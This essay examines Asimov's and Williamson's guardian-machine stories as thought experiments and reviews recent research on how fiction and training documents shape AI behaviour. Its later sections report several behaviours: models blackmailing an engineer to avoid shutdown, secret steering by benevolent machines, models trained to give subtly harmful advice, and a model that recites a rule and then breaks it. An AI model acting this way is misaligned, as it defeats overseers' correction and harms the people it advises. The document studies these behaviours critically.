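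Davies (2024), in *Miščević On Thought Experiments*, agrees that some fiction counts as a thought experiment even on a strict definition, which requires the author to aim mainly at knowledge and to avoid ambiguity. A possible example is *The Third Man*, which on some accounts Graham Greene wrote to answer E. M. Forster's view that loyalty to friends should outweigh loyalty to country. "With Folded Hands" comes fairly close to meeting this definition, but *The Humanoids* does not, because no two reviewers read its ending the same way.

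Davies is more doubtful about what readers learn. He reports Jerome Stolnitz's objection that a novel offers a single unreal example, which the author has rigged to support the lesson. One reply is that readers test a story against things they already know but could not easily put into words. Vidmar explains in *Thought Experiments, Hypotheses, and Cognitive Dimension of Literary Fiction* that, on Davies's account, this requires "reliability in the reader" rather than in the author. Readers of Williamson know enough about salesmen and anxious parents to judge whether Aurora Underhill would accept a free trial, but they have no comparable knowledge of anything like the central brain on Wing IV.

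A coherent story can still refute a claim that something is impossible. If an engineer argues that a machine that always keeps the Prime Directive must leave people free, one consistent counterexample from Williamson is enough to show a gap in the argument. His story cannot show how many such machines would behave like the humanoids, and ten more stories with the same idea would not help, because they are not observations of real machines.

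Readers may also absorb an author's assumptions along with the argument. Borstner and Todorović describe an experiment in which two groups read the same story, but only one group knew it was fiction. The group that knew was more likely to accept the story's false claims, such as the claim that mental illness is contagious. At least six assumptions in the guardian stories deserve more suspicion than readers usually give them.

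### Rules that bind perfectly

Asimov's engineers build the Three Laws into a robot's brain, and a robot caught between them usually seizes up before it disobeys. Real engineers would have to get the rules into the machine and then check that they had succeeded. Roger Clarke, in *Asimov's Laws of Robotics*, argues that Asimov's scheme depends on extra laws that he left unstated to cover this. One would forbid a robot to act unless the Laws governed its actions, and another would forbid it to help build any robot that wasn't bound by them. Clarke also doubts that anyone could adequately test whether a complex military system would comply when facing a hostile opponent.

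Developers of current AI systems instill rules largely through training and then test how the systems behave, but this doesn't guarantee that the systems will follow the rules. Failures are therefore harder to diagnose than in the stories. When a humanoid operates on Sledge, readers can blame the Prime Directive, because Williamson has told them that the humanoids follow it faithfully. When a real machine fails, the rule might be bad, or the machine might never have properly learned a good rule. Rewriting the rule would help only in the first case.

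Loose rules would also weaken the limits that make Asimov's Machines tolerable. According to Calvin, Vrasayana kept a job in his industry only because the First Law let the Machine do no more than minimal harm.

### The Three Laws as engineering

Clarke reads Asimov's stories as a long thought experiment about a design. Many of the problems he finds are in the wording. In one story, a man orders a robot to pull a bar toward itself "firmly". The robot is much stronger than a person, so it bends the bar and ruins the controls of a vital experiment. Clarke also wonders whether a burglar could disable a robot security guard just by ordering it to do nothing until someone calls its name.

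Clarke concludes that it is "not possible to reliably constrain the behavior of robots" with a set of rules. Asimov's stories cannot support a conclusion that broad, because Asimov chose the failures. Clarke's own attempt to write down the laws that Asimov left out is better evidence, because the list grew and each addition brought new ambiguities. He expected that a real code would have to come from a political process and would probably consist of "fuzzy generalities" that no programmer could use.

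Murphy and Woods (2009), in *Beyond Asimov*, object that the Three Laws put nearly all the responsibility on the robot. They wanted engineers to consider "operational morality", which connects what a robot does to the decisions of those who design, buy and deploy it. Their alternative laws remind developers of their legal and professional duties. They also call for robots that can respond to people and transfer control smoothly. Sledge, who locked the Prime Directive too early, gave the humanoids neither ability in any useful form. Asimov and Williamson spend far more time on the machines' reasoning than on what the makers should have checked.

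*Bridging the Ethical Gap* (IEEE Intelligent Systems, 2016) also objects that Murphy and Woods's laws, like Asimov's, assume a robot can make moral decisions.

The philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson criticized Asimov's Laws partly for what they allow people to do to robots. In "Asimov's 'Three Laws of Robotics' and Machine Metaethics" (2008), she discusses Asimov's "The Bicentennial Man" (1976), in which two bullies order a robot named Andrew to undress and consider making him take himself apart. The Second Law requires Andrew to obey. Anderson adapts Immanuel Kant's argument about animals to robots, arguing that even if they have no moral standing, people who abuse something so much like a person may become crueler to one another. She therefore considers the Laws an unsatisfactory basis for machine ethics, whatever moral status robots have.

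Asimov's defenders can reply that he wrote the Laws to fail in interesting ways. Clarke quotes Asimov as saying that they contained "just enough ambiguity" to supply the conflicts he needed for new stories. Murphy and Woods also call the Laws a literary device. According to *Want Responsible Robotics?* (2009), an Ohio State University news release, Woods believes Asimov never meant engineers to follow them to the letter.

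This is a good defense of Asimov, though he complicated it himself. In 1981 he called the Laws "the only way in which rational human beings can deal with robots", but added, sadly, that human beings are not always rational (quoted in *Isaac Asimov's Critique of Algorithmic Thinking*, Social Science Space, 2025). He seems to have thought the Laws were right in spirit and also enjoyed breaking them.

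The defense makes the stories weaker evidence. If Asimov picked rules because they failed in entertaining ways, we can't use the number of failures in his books to estimate how often carefully tested rules would fail.

### The cotton buyers

Calvin's Machines can predict how far each executive will stray from their advice, but Hiram Mackenzie, the administrator of the Northern Region, gives Byerley a reason to doubt that they know so much. Cotton buyers pull a tuft from a random bale, look at it, tease it apart, listen to it crackle and touch it with their tongues, then place the bale in one of about a dozen classes. Mackenzie guesses that they unconsciously weigh several dozen things. No chemist knows what all of them are, and the buyers cannot explain their judgment, so, he says, "we have nothing to feed the Machine."

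The economist Friedrich Hayek published a related argument five years before the story, in "The Use of Knowledge in Society" (1945). He thought the main difficulty in planning an economy was using knowledge that no single person has in full. Much of it concerns "the particular circumstances of time and place", such as which ship is about to sail half empty. People on the spot can act on such facts before a central office could collect them. Prices let them cooperate without sharing everything they know. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises and people use less of it, though most of them never learn why.

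Mackenzie's example is less convincing now, because a modern machine could learn to grade cotton from thousands of tufts that buyers had already classified, without anybody writing down the rule. Hayek's point holds up better, because some knowledge exists only after a person has a reason to look for it, and people may hide what they know from a planner they distrust. The Machines could watch prices, but they would learn less from them if every firm set its output on the Machines' advice, since prices would then mostly reflect the Machines' own judgments.

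Asimov questioned prediction in other stories too. In "The Machine That Won the War" (1961), as Clarke recounts, a wartime computer receives poor data, and its managers secretly adjust the figures by intuition. The director, unaware of the adjustments, distrusts the results anyway and makes his own decisions. In the Foundation stories, Hari Seldon's psychohistory fails because no statistical model had allowed for the Mule, a mutant conqueror.

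Imperfect prediction would make adjusted advice fail more often, but it would do much more damage to the policy of removing troublemakers. Suppose 10 executives in 10,000 would wreck the economy, and the Machine correctly identifies 90% of the dangerous ones and 95% of the harmless ones. That would be impressive accuracy for a forecast about human behavior.

| | Executives | Machine marks as dangerous |
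|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 10 | 9 |
| Harmless | 9,990 | about 500 |

More than 98% of the people who lost their posts would have been harmless. Calvin can describe a few gentle dismissals only because she assumes the Machines choose the right men.

### Guardians that disagree

The humanoids share one brain, and the four Machines use one another's results without any sign of conflict. Real guardian machines might belong to rival companies or governments and have different instructions. A real equivalent of the Northern Machine, for example, might have the task of protecting the North.

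Disagreement between guardian machines would give people some protection. A second guardian in Vrasayana's city might have warned him about the new iodine plant. Clarke thinks that long-lasting institutions need every authority to answer to another. He notes that the Three Laws don't cover how robots should supervise each other.

The protection that several guardians provide depends on how different they are from one another. If each of three guardians misses a certain kind of mistake one time in ten, and they fail independently, all three miss it one time in a thousand. If they are copies of the same system, they may all miss it together one time in ten, so the number of guardians is a poor measure of safety.

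Several guardians could also do harm that none of them planned. In Asimov's *The Naked Sun* (1957), a person tells one robot to put a chemical in a glass of milk and another to serve the milk. Neither robot knows enough to refuse, and the drinker dies. Two guardians might also each conclude that the other was the greatest threat to the people it protects. Williamson's humanoids are frightening because a single brain runs them all and nobody can escape them, but this also means that the people in his story don't face a war between protectors.

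### One scale for every harm

Calvin talks as if the Machines could work out the "ultimate good of humanity" with enough data, and she is sure they have the answer. To find an answer, they would have to compare hurt pride, lost jobs and broken bones on a single scale.

Suppose closing an old steelworks would prevent 100 injuries a year and put 1,000 people out of work. If a lost job counts as a twentieth of an injury, the job losses equal 50 injuries and the closure is worthwhile. If a lost job counts as a fifth of an injury, they equal 200 and it is not. Better forecasts can improve the estimates of injuries and job losses, but they cannot determine how much a lost job should count relative to an injury.

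People weigh safety against independence differently, even in their own lives. An article in The Conversation considers a care robot whose elderly owner wants to take a steep walk. She might reasonably prefer the risk of a fall to constant supervision, and the article concludes that the robot should respect this, within limits. The First Law would require the robot to interfere. A robot that counted lost independence as a harm might let her go, but someone would still have to decide how much weight to give independence.

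Without a single scale for ranking outcomes, Calvin's strongest claim becomes much weaker. The Machines might predict the effects of every policy better than people and still have no special authority to choose one. Their choice would be a political decision, and their secrecy would keep people from noticing that there was a decision to make.

### Whose good?

Calvin also assumes that the Machines steer people for humanity's benefit. Philosophers have a well-known example with a similar weakness, in which torturing a terrorist is the only way to find his bomb in time. In *In defence of fictional examples*, Fisher discusses Katherine Furman's complaint that this story leaves out how unreliable torture is, since people in pain often say anything to make it stop. Readers may agree that torture would be right in the imaginary case but learn very little about any real one.

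"The Evitable Conflict" misleads in the same way if readers take it as a defense of secret control. People object to secret control largely because whoever has it may be mistaken or selfish, and Asimov rules out both. That leaves the question of whether people should mind being steered by something that is always right and always kind. It's a good question, but nobody is likely to face it with a real machine.

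Clarke points out that the Three Laws protect a machine's owner no more than anyone else, whereas organizations generally design real computer systems for their own benefit. An AI adviser could bias its recommendations toward the company that runs it, and outsiders might not be able to distinguish this from a bias toward the public good. Customers would need to know who chose the adviser's goal, and they could not learn that from good results alone.

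Fisher allows that a novel can help to show that something really happens if it reflects real conditions, as *To Kill a Mockingbird* reflects actual racial injustice. By that standard, Williamson's free trials and obliging bankers are more useful than his humanoids' selflessness, because companies really do give things away to drive out competitors.

### Calvin's guess

Asimov gives Calvin the role of the expert who often explains everything at the end of a mystery story, but she calls her theory "a guess based on a lifetime's experience with robots". That experience is a reason to listen to her, though none of it was with machines that secretly ran the world.

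Susan Calvin's theory fits almost any outcome. She can attribute an on-time canal to the Machine's good advice and a late one to its plan to remove the engineer. If a member of the Society for Humanity loses his job, she can say the Machine eased him out. The directors of World Steel still have their jobs, but she says they will lose control later, without giving a date. When the Machine declines to explain itself, she takes this as a sign that it is hiding something. If it had blamed missing data, she could have said it was sparing Byerley's feelings.

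Clarke's summary of the story explains the same errors differently. He says the Machines make mistakes on purpose so that people will think them fallible and feel that they still have a role. This sounds as plausible as Calvin's theory, and it gives the Machines no reason to target the Society. Byerley first thinks that members of the Society ignore good advice and get bad results, but Calvin talks him out of it.

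Byerley could have looked for evidence that separated the three.

| Test | Calvin: the Machines target the Society | Clarke: the Machines want to seem fallible | Byerley: members ignore good advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submit the canal problem under Villafranca's name, then under a loyal engineer's | The answers differ | Either answer may contain an error | The answers match |
| Compare members with outsiders who ignore advice equally often | Members lose their posts more often | No difference | No difference |
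| Map the errors across the economy | They cluster around members | They are widely scattered | They appear wherever people ignore advice |

Officials nearly ran the first test when they reran Villafranca's data. If they had changed only the name on the problem and repeated the test with other engineers, they might have learned whether he was telling the truth about the Machine's first answer.

A Machine as clever as Calvin believes would probably recognize a test and answer honestly until it was over. The second comparison would be harder to hide, because people know when they have lost their jobs. Calvin could also have listed the World Steel directors she expected to be gone within a year and sealed the list in an envelope. If all the directors on the list left and the others stayed, her theory would be more credible. If they all kept their posts, she could say that the Machines were waiting,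 but Byerley would probably be less convinced.

People dealing with real machines would be in Byerley's position before Calvin explains her theory, with a few odd failures and several possible explanations. They could easily miss a machine that was steering them. They could also become so attached to a theory like hers that they saw a hidden plan in every delayed project.

### Six assumptions at once

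Each assumption may seem reasonable by itself. Suppose a reader gives each of the following a 70% chance of being true of some future guardian:

- Its rules bind it perfectly.
- It predicts people almost perfectly.
- It acts as one coordinated mind.
- It can measure every harm on a single scale.
- Its steering really is benign.
- An expert can work out correctly what it is doing.

If the six are independent, the chance that all of them hold is

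0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 0.12

or about 12%. Every further detail lowers the figure, although details usually make a story more convincing.

The assumptions are probably not independent. Engineers who understood their machine well enough to make its rules bind perfectly would also have a better chance of making it benign. Suppose there is an even chance that engineers reach that level of understanding, and that each assumption has a 90% chance of holding if they do and a 50% chance if they don't. Each assumption still has a 70% chance overall, but the chance that all six hold is now about 27%. Some assumptions could also work against each other. A machine that predicted people almost perfectly might be better at keeping experts from finding out what it was doing. If we know only that each assumption has a 70% chance of holding, the chance that all six hold could be anywhere from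 zero to 70%.

Yudkowsky's complaint applies even without this calculation. He treats the plot of *The Matrix* as a 100-bit proposition, which means that picking it out from the alternatives takes about as much evidence as identifying the results of 100 coin tosses. He thinks a person needs 98 bits of evidence before the plot deserves separate attention. A 12% chance corresponds to about three bits, so the six assumptions are a small part of what Asimov had to make up.

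Guardian machines are still worth worrying about, because the low figure is only the chance of a future very much like Asimov's. People could lose control in other ways. For example, a machine with unreliable rules, mediocre forecasts and a selfish owner could steer an economy if enough people kept taking its advice.

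## Have the stories been tested on AI systems, or shaped them?

In *SciFi-Benchmark*, Sermanet, Majumdar and Sindhwani (2025) at Google DeepMind put dilemmas from 824 films, television series, stories and non-fiction books to real AI systems and compared the answers with what the fictional machines did. Their list includes "The Evitable Conflict", "Liar!", "Little Lost Robot" and *Robots and Empire*, but neither of Williamson's humanoid stories.

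### 824 works and three judges

The researchers asked a language model, which learns to write from a huge amount of existing text, to recall moments when a fictional machine made an important decision. They did not work from the original texts. For each moment, the model described the situation, what the machine did, and other things it could have done, some good and some bad. This produced 9,056 questions and 53,384 possible answers.

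Working from memory, the model got some plots wrong. In *The Terminator*, the military computer Skynet attacks people because it sees them as a threat to itself. In the generated question, Skynet acts on "the imperative to preserve life on this planet", which makes it sound more like a guardian machine. The researchers argue that an altered dilemma can be just as hard as the original. That is fair for testing AI systems, but the altered questions are a poor guide to the stories.

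Three people then judged a small part of the set, marking 264 answers to 51 questions as desirable, undesirable or neutral. These questions came from six works, including *WALL-E*, *2001: A Space Odyssey* and Asimov's "Runaround". "The Evitable Conflict" was not among the six, so nobody judged answers based on it. The main results use only the 189 answers on which all three agreed, which probably leaves out the hardest cases.

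The researchers tested Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model now several generations old. It marked each answer as acceptable or not, first without rules and then with various sets of written rules. The researchers repeated the test after telling the model to swap its ideas of good and bad, to see whether the rules would still hold.

| Who decided | Agreement with the judges | Agreement after the swap |
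|---|---|---|
| The fictional machines | 21.2% | |
| Gemini without rules | 79.4% | 23.3% |
| Gemini with "Do what is best for humanity" | 91.0% | 44.4% |
| Gemini with the Three Laws | 91.0% | 70.9% |
| Gemini with the Three Laws, amended once by an AI | 95.8% | 45.0% |
| Gemini with 128 rules drawn from science fiction, amended ten times | 91.5% | 92.3% |

The gap between Gemini and the fictional machines is less impressive than it looks. Each fictional machine is scored on the one thing it did, and fiction writers often need it to do something terrible. Gemini only had to sort a list of answers, and guessing would have got about half of them right.

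The benefit of written rules is also uncertain. The researchers asked Gemini whether an answer was desirable when there were no rules, but when there were rules they asked whether the answer broke them, which is usually an easier question. They also tried 182 sets of rules, so the best score was probably partly due to luck. The amended Three Laws beat the original by nine answers out of 189.

"Do what is best for humanity" is close to Asimov's Zeroth Law, and it worked as well as the Three Laws until the researchers tampered with Gemini's idea of "best". A rule such as "Do not exit the fenced area" doesn't depend on that idea. But the set of rules that held up best after the tampering was more than 300,000 characters long, so few people would ever read it.

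### A dilemma that announces itself

If asked whether to warn a man like Vrasayana or quietly approve a better factory next door, a current model would probably choose the warning. But the Machine is never given that explicit choice, and any bias against its enemies would be visible only across many ordinary approvals.

A better test would put a model in charge of a simulated economy for months and then compare how it treated its supporters and its critics. SciFi-Benchmark includes no such test. Sermanet and colleagues acknowledge that an AI system might also deceive people or secretly pursue other aims. They add that the stories were already in the model's training data, so its answers might not carry over to new situations. For example, a model trained on hundreds of essays about *2001* can repeat their judgment that HAL 9000 should have opened the pod bay doors.

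The researchers also asked a language model to label the reasons for bad decisions across 783 works. The most common was misinterpreting instructions (14.8%), followed by "utilitarian calculation" (14.6%). They concluded that the first kind of failure is unrealistic because modern AI has too much common sense. Even if they are right, this offers little reassurance about Calvin's Machines, which understand their instructions and ruin Vrasayana because of a calculation.

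### What happens when a model reads about AI?

Stories could also affect AI systems directly, because language models learn from text that includes them. If most of the machines in that text lie or rebel, a model playing the part of an AI assistant might do the same. Researchers call this self-fulfilling misalignment, with "misalignment" meaning behavior that goes against what people intended.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested the idea by training four models that differed only in the text about AI they were trained on. Each was small by current standards, with 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns). The researchers trained one model on ordinary web text and another on web text with most material about AI removed, including villains such as HAL. They trained the other two on ordinary text plus invented documents, about 1% of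 the total, in which AI systems behaved badly for one model and well for the other. Each model then chose between a good and a bad action in thousands of scenarios.

| What the model read | Bad choices, scenarios like those in the added documents | Bad choices, scenarios from a textbook |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Most AI text removed | 31% | 22% |
| Badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
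| Well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples made far more difference than adding bad ones. Some of the effect survived the later training that turns a model into an assistant. When the researchers prompted the finished models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the one trained with added good examples made bad choices 9% of the time, against 34% for the one trained on ordinary text. Even the model trained with extra bad examples ended up better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that a behavior may be easier to train out of a model that was trained on many examples of it.

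The added documents included science fiction passages, but also research papers, news articles and textbook chapters, and the researchers had written them to match many of the test scenarios, so most of this was not a test of fiction. The researchers also tried using only stories. One collection added a cheerful, loyal AI companion to classic novels such as *Huckleberry Finn*, and another contained 28,872 stories about a virtuous being that was not called an AI. Neither worked nearly as well as the targeted documents. The researchers think this may be because much of a story's text is plot and scenery, or because a small model can't apply a lesson from a river journey to a question about shutting down an AI.

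### OpenAI and Anthropic get different results

In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reported an attempt to repeat the result with a larger and more capable model, similar to the company's o4-mini. The researchers gave one copy of the model 230,000 of the documents about well-behaved AI, another the same number about badly behaved AI, and a third none. They then trained all three to reason.

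On multiple-choice questions like those in the original study, the copies ranked in the expected order, but the gaps were smaller. In most of the chat tests, the copy that had read about good AI scored about the same as the one that had read about bad AI, and neither did worse than the third copy. Tests where the models carried out tasks, such as writing code, showed no clear difference overall. OpenAI suggested that reading about AI misbehavior of either kind might make the issue more prominent to a model. The researchers left out the usual safety training, so the experiment does not show how the documents would affect a finished product.

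*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports better results from Anthropic. In earlier tests, the company's Claude models had sometimes blackmailed a fictional engineer to avoid being shut down. The researchers think Claude treated the scenario as the start of a dramatic story and behaved as an AI in such a story would. Training a model on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, along with stories about admirable AI systems, cut its blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. Adding about 12,000 stories to the documents cut blackmail and similar behavior by a factor of 1.3 to 3, though many of the stories were only about difficult conversations.

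The two companies used different documents, tests and later training, so their results do not really contradict each other. Anthropic's stories also explained why the characters acted as they did. In a related experiment, Kutasov and colleagues trained Claude on about 10,000 examples of an AI refusing to misbehave, and its rate of misbehavior fell only from 22% to 15%. When the examples included more ethical reasoning, the rate fell to about 3%. The best of these examples came from a model that the researchers had told to oppose deception, work openly and leave final decisions to humans, almost the reverse of how Calvin's Machines behave.

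The Ars Technica headline *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026) goes further than the evidence. Anthropic's researchers wrote that Claude "most likely" learned its expectations of AI from science fiction. They showed that good stories help, but that doesn't establish that science fiction caused the problem. They also found that Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse in one scenario when the AI had a name other than Claude, which fits their explanation but doesn't specifically implicate fiction. Tice and colleagues came closer to testing the cause when they removed text about AI, but they removed technical discussions along with the fiction.

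### Kind machines that take over

None of these studies separates benevolent controllers from hostile machines. Their good examples include loyal companions and AI systems that accept human decisions, and their bad examples include systems that deceive people or seek power. A humanoid could fit either group, because it is polite, devoted and wants nothing for itself, but it also takes away Aurora Underhill's kitchen. Someone collecting stories about caring machines to train an AI might include one about the humanoids by mistake.

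*Story Imprinting* (2026) gives a reason to worry about this. The researchers trained models on short stories about people, with no AI characters. In one experiment, 100 of 6,000 stories showed a helpful person who began giving subtly harmful advice after being insulted. After training on these stories, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 gave harmful advice in 16% of conversations with rude users and in none with polite ones.

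The researchers also found that an AI assistant tended to adopt the habits of the characters it most resembled. They wrote stories in which helpful characters started talking about bees when told not to do something, while dismissive characters talked about crows. After training, the assistant was more likely to talk about bees.

If the same is true of fictional machines, a humanoid might influence an AI assistant more than the Terminator does, because the assistant, like the humanoid, is polite and eager to help. This is speculation, since *Story Imprinting* used human characters and mostly small, artificial habits. But researchers could test it by writing each plot in four versions, with a machine that is either kind or hostile and that either takes over people's decisions or leaves those decisions to them.

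Researchers could train a copy of a model on each version of the stories, then have each copy advise people who were about to do something legal but risky, such as quitting a job to start a restaurant. If the copy that had read about kind controllers hid options or slanted the facts most often, developers would need to check more than whether the machines in their training stories were kind.

### What the companies' rules cover

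AI companies also publish rules for how their models should behave, and some of these rules apply to the methods in these stories. In the October 27, 2025 version of its *Model Spec*, OpenAI promises not to allow people to use its models for manipulation, "for undermining human autonomy, or eroding participation in civic processes". This mainly concerns what people do with a model, but an earlier OpenAI announcement says the model itself should avoid "steering users with an agenda".

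OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, from March 2026, addresses the Zeroth Law almost directly. It describes benefiting humanity as the company's goal, but "not a goal we want our models to pursue autonomously". Models should instead follow a chain of command made up of the Model Spec and instructions from OpenAI, developers and users. This would stop Calvin's argument at its third step, where a duty to people becomes a duty to humanity. It also makes a model's conduct depend heavily on who gives the instructions.

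| Method in the stories | Does OpenAI's wording cover it? |
|---|---|
| Taking charge for humanity's good | Yes, because models should not pursue that goal on their own |
| Adjusted advice that serves the machine's own target | Yes, as steering with an agenda |
| Adjusted advice that helps a user reach the user's own target | Unclear, because the agenda is the user's |
| Withholding a warning | Partly, because OpenAI promises access to "safety-critical information" in its consumer products, but a coming bankruptcy may not count |
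| Approving a rival's factory | Only if someone can show why the model did it |
| Free service that leaves people dependent | A matter of judgment about what undermines autonomy |

Anthropic also wants Claude to avoid manipulation and hidden agendas, but it generally prefers good values and judgment to strict rules, because judgment can adapt to new situations. *Claude's Constitution* sets out this approach. It is the company's "final authority" on what Claude's character should be, and it plays a part in training. Relying on judgment could help with the nearest unblocked strategy, because a Claude that understood why it should not secretly ruin a critic would not need a separate rule about factory licenses.

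Anthropic admits that judgment is harder to predict and check than a rule. According to its constitution, firm rules make more sense when mistakes would be very serious or when judgment may not be reliable enough. Both conditions would apply to a machine that planned the world economy, so there is a good case for giving it a firm rule against secretly steering people.

The constitution describes good values as genuine care combined with practical wisdom. Calvin believes the Machines have both, yet they don't tell anyone what they are doing. A guardian with these values would avoid acting as they do only if its idea of wisdom included leaving some decisions to people who might get them wrong.

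### Reciting a rule and following it

Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may not always live up to the constitution. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) showed how far a model's behavior can drift from rules it has read, using models of up to 110 billion parameters. The models' invented job was to choose ships for trading trips. Some models read documents about dispatchers who followed a seven-clause Charter, and others read about dispatchers who maximized profit. All then practiced on 8,192 examples in which both approaches led to the same choice.

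When the researchers later made the two approaches conflict, the largest model that had read about the Charter followed it 90% of the time. They then repeated the training but replaced 164 of the practice examples, or 2%, with ones that favored profit. After this training, the model followed the Charter only 13% of the time, though in conversation it explained and endorsed the Charter about as well as before. In another experiment, a model that could reason before answering sometimes quoted the Charter word for word but then picked the profitable ship.

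Rules without examples also worked poorly. In a further test, the researchers gave examples of following five of the clauses but none for the other two. The largest model followed those two 53% of the time, compared with 19% for a model that had never read the Charter. For a smaller model, the figures were 37% and 26%.

The ships and the Charter are artificial, and Baines and colleagues point out that AI companies may use better methods than theirs. Still, just asking the model about the Charter would not have revealed the change in its behavior.
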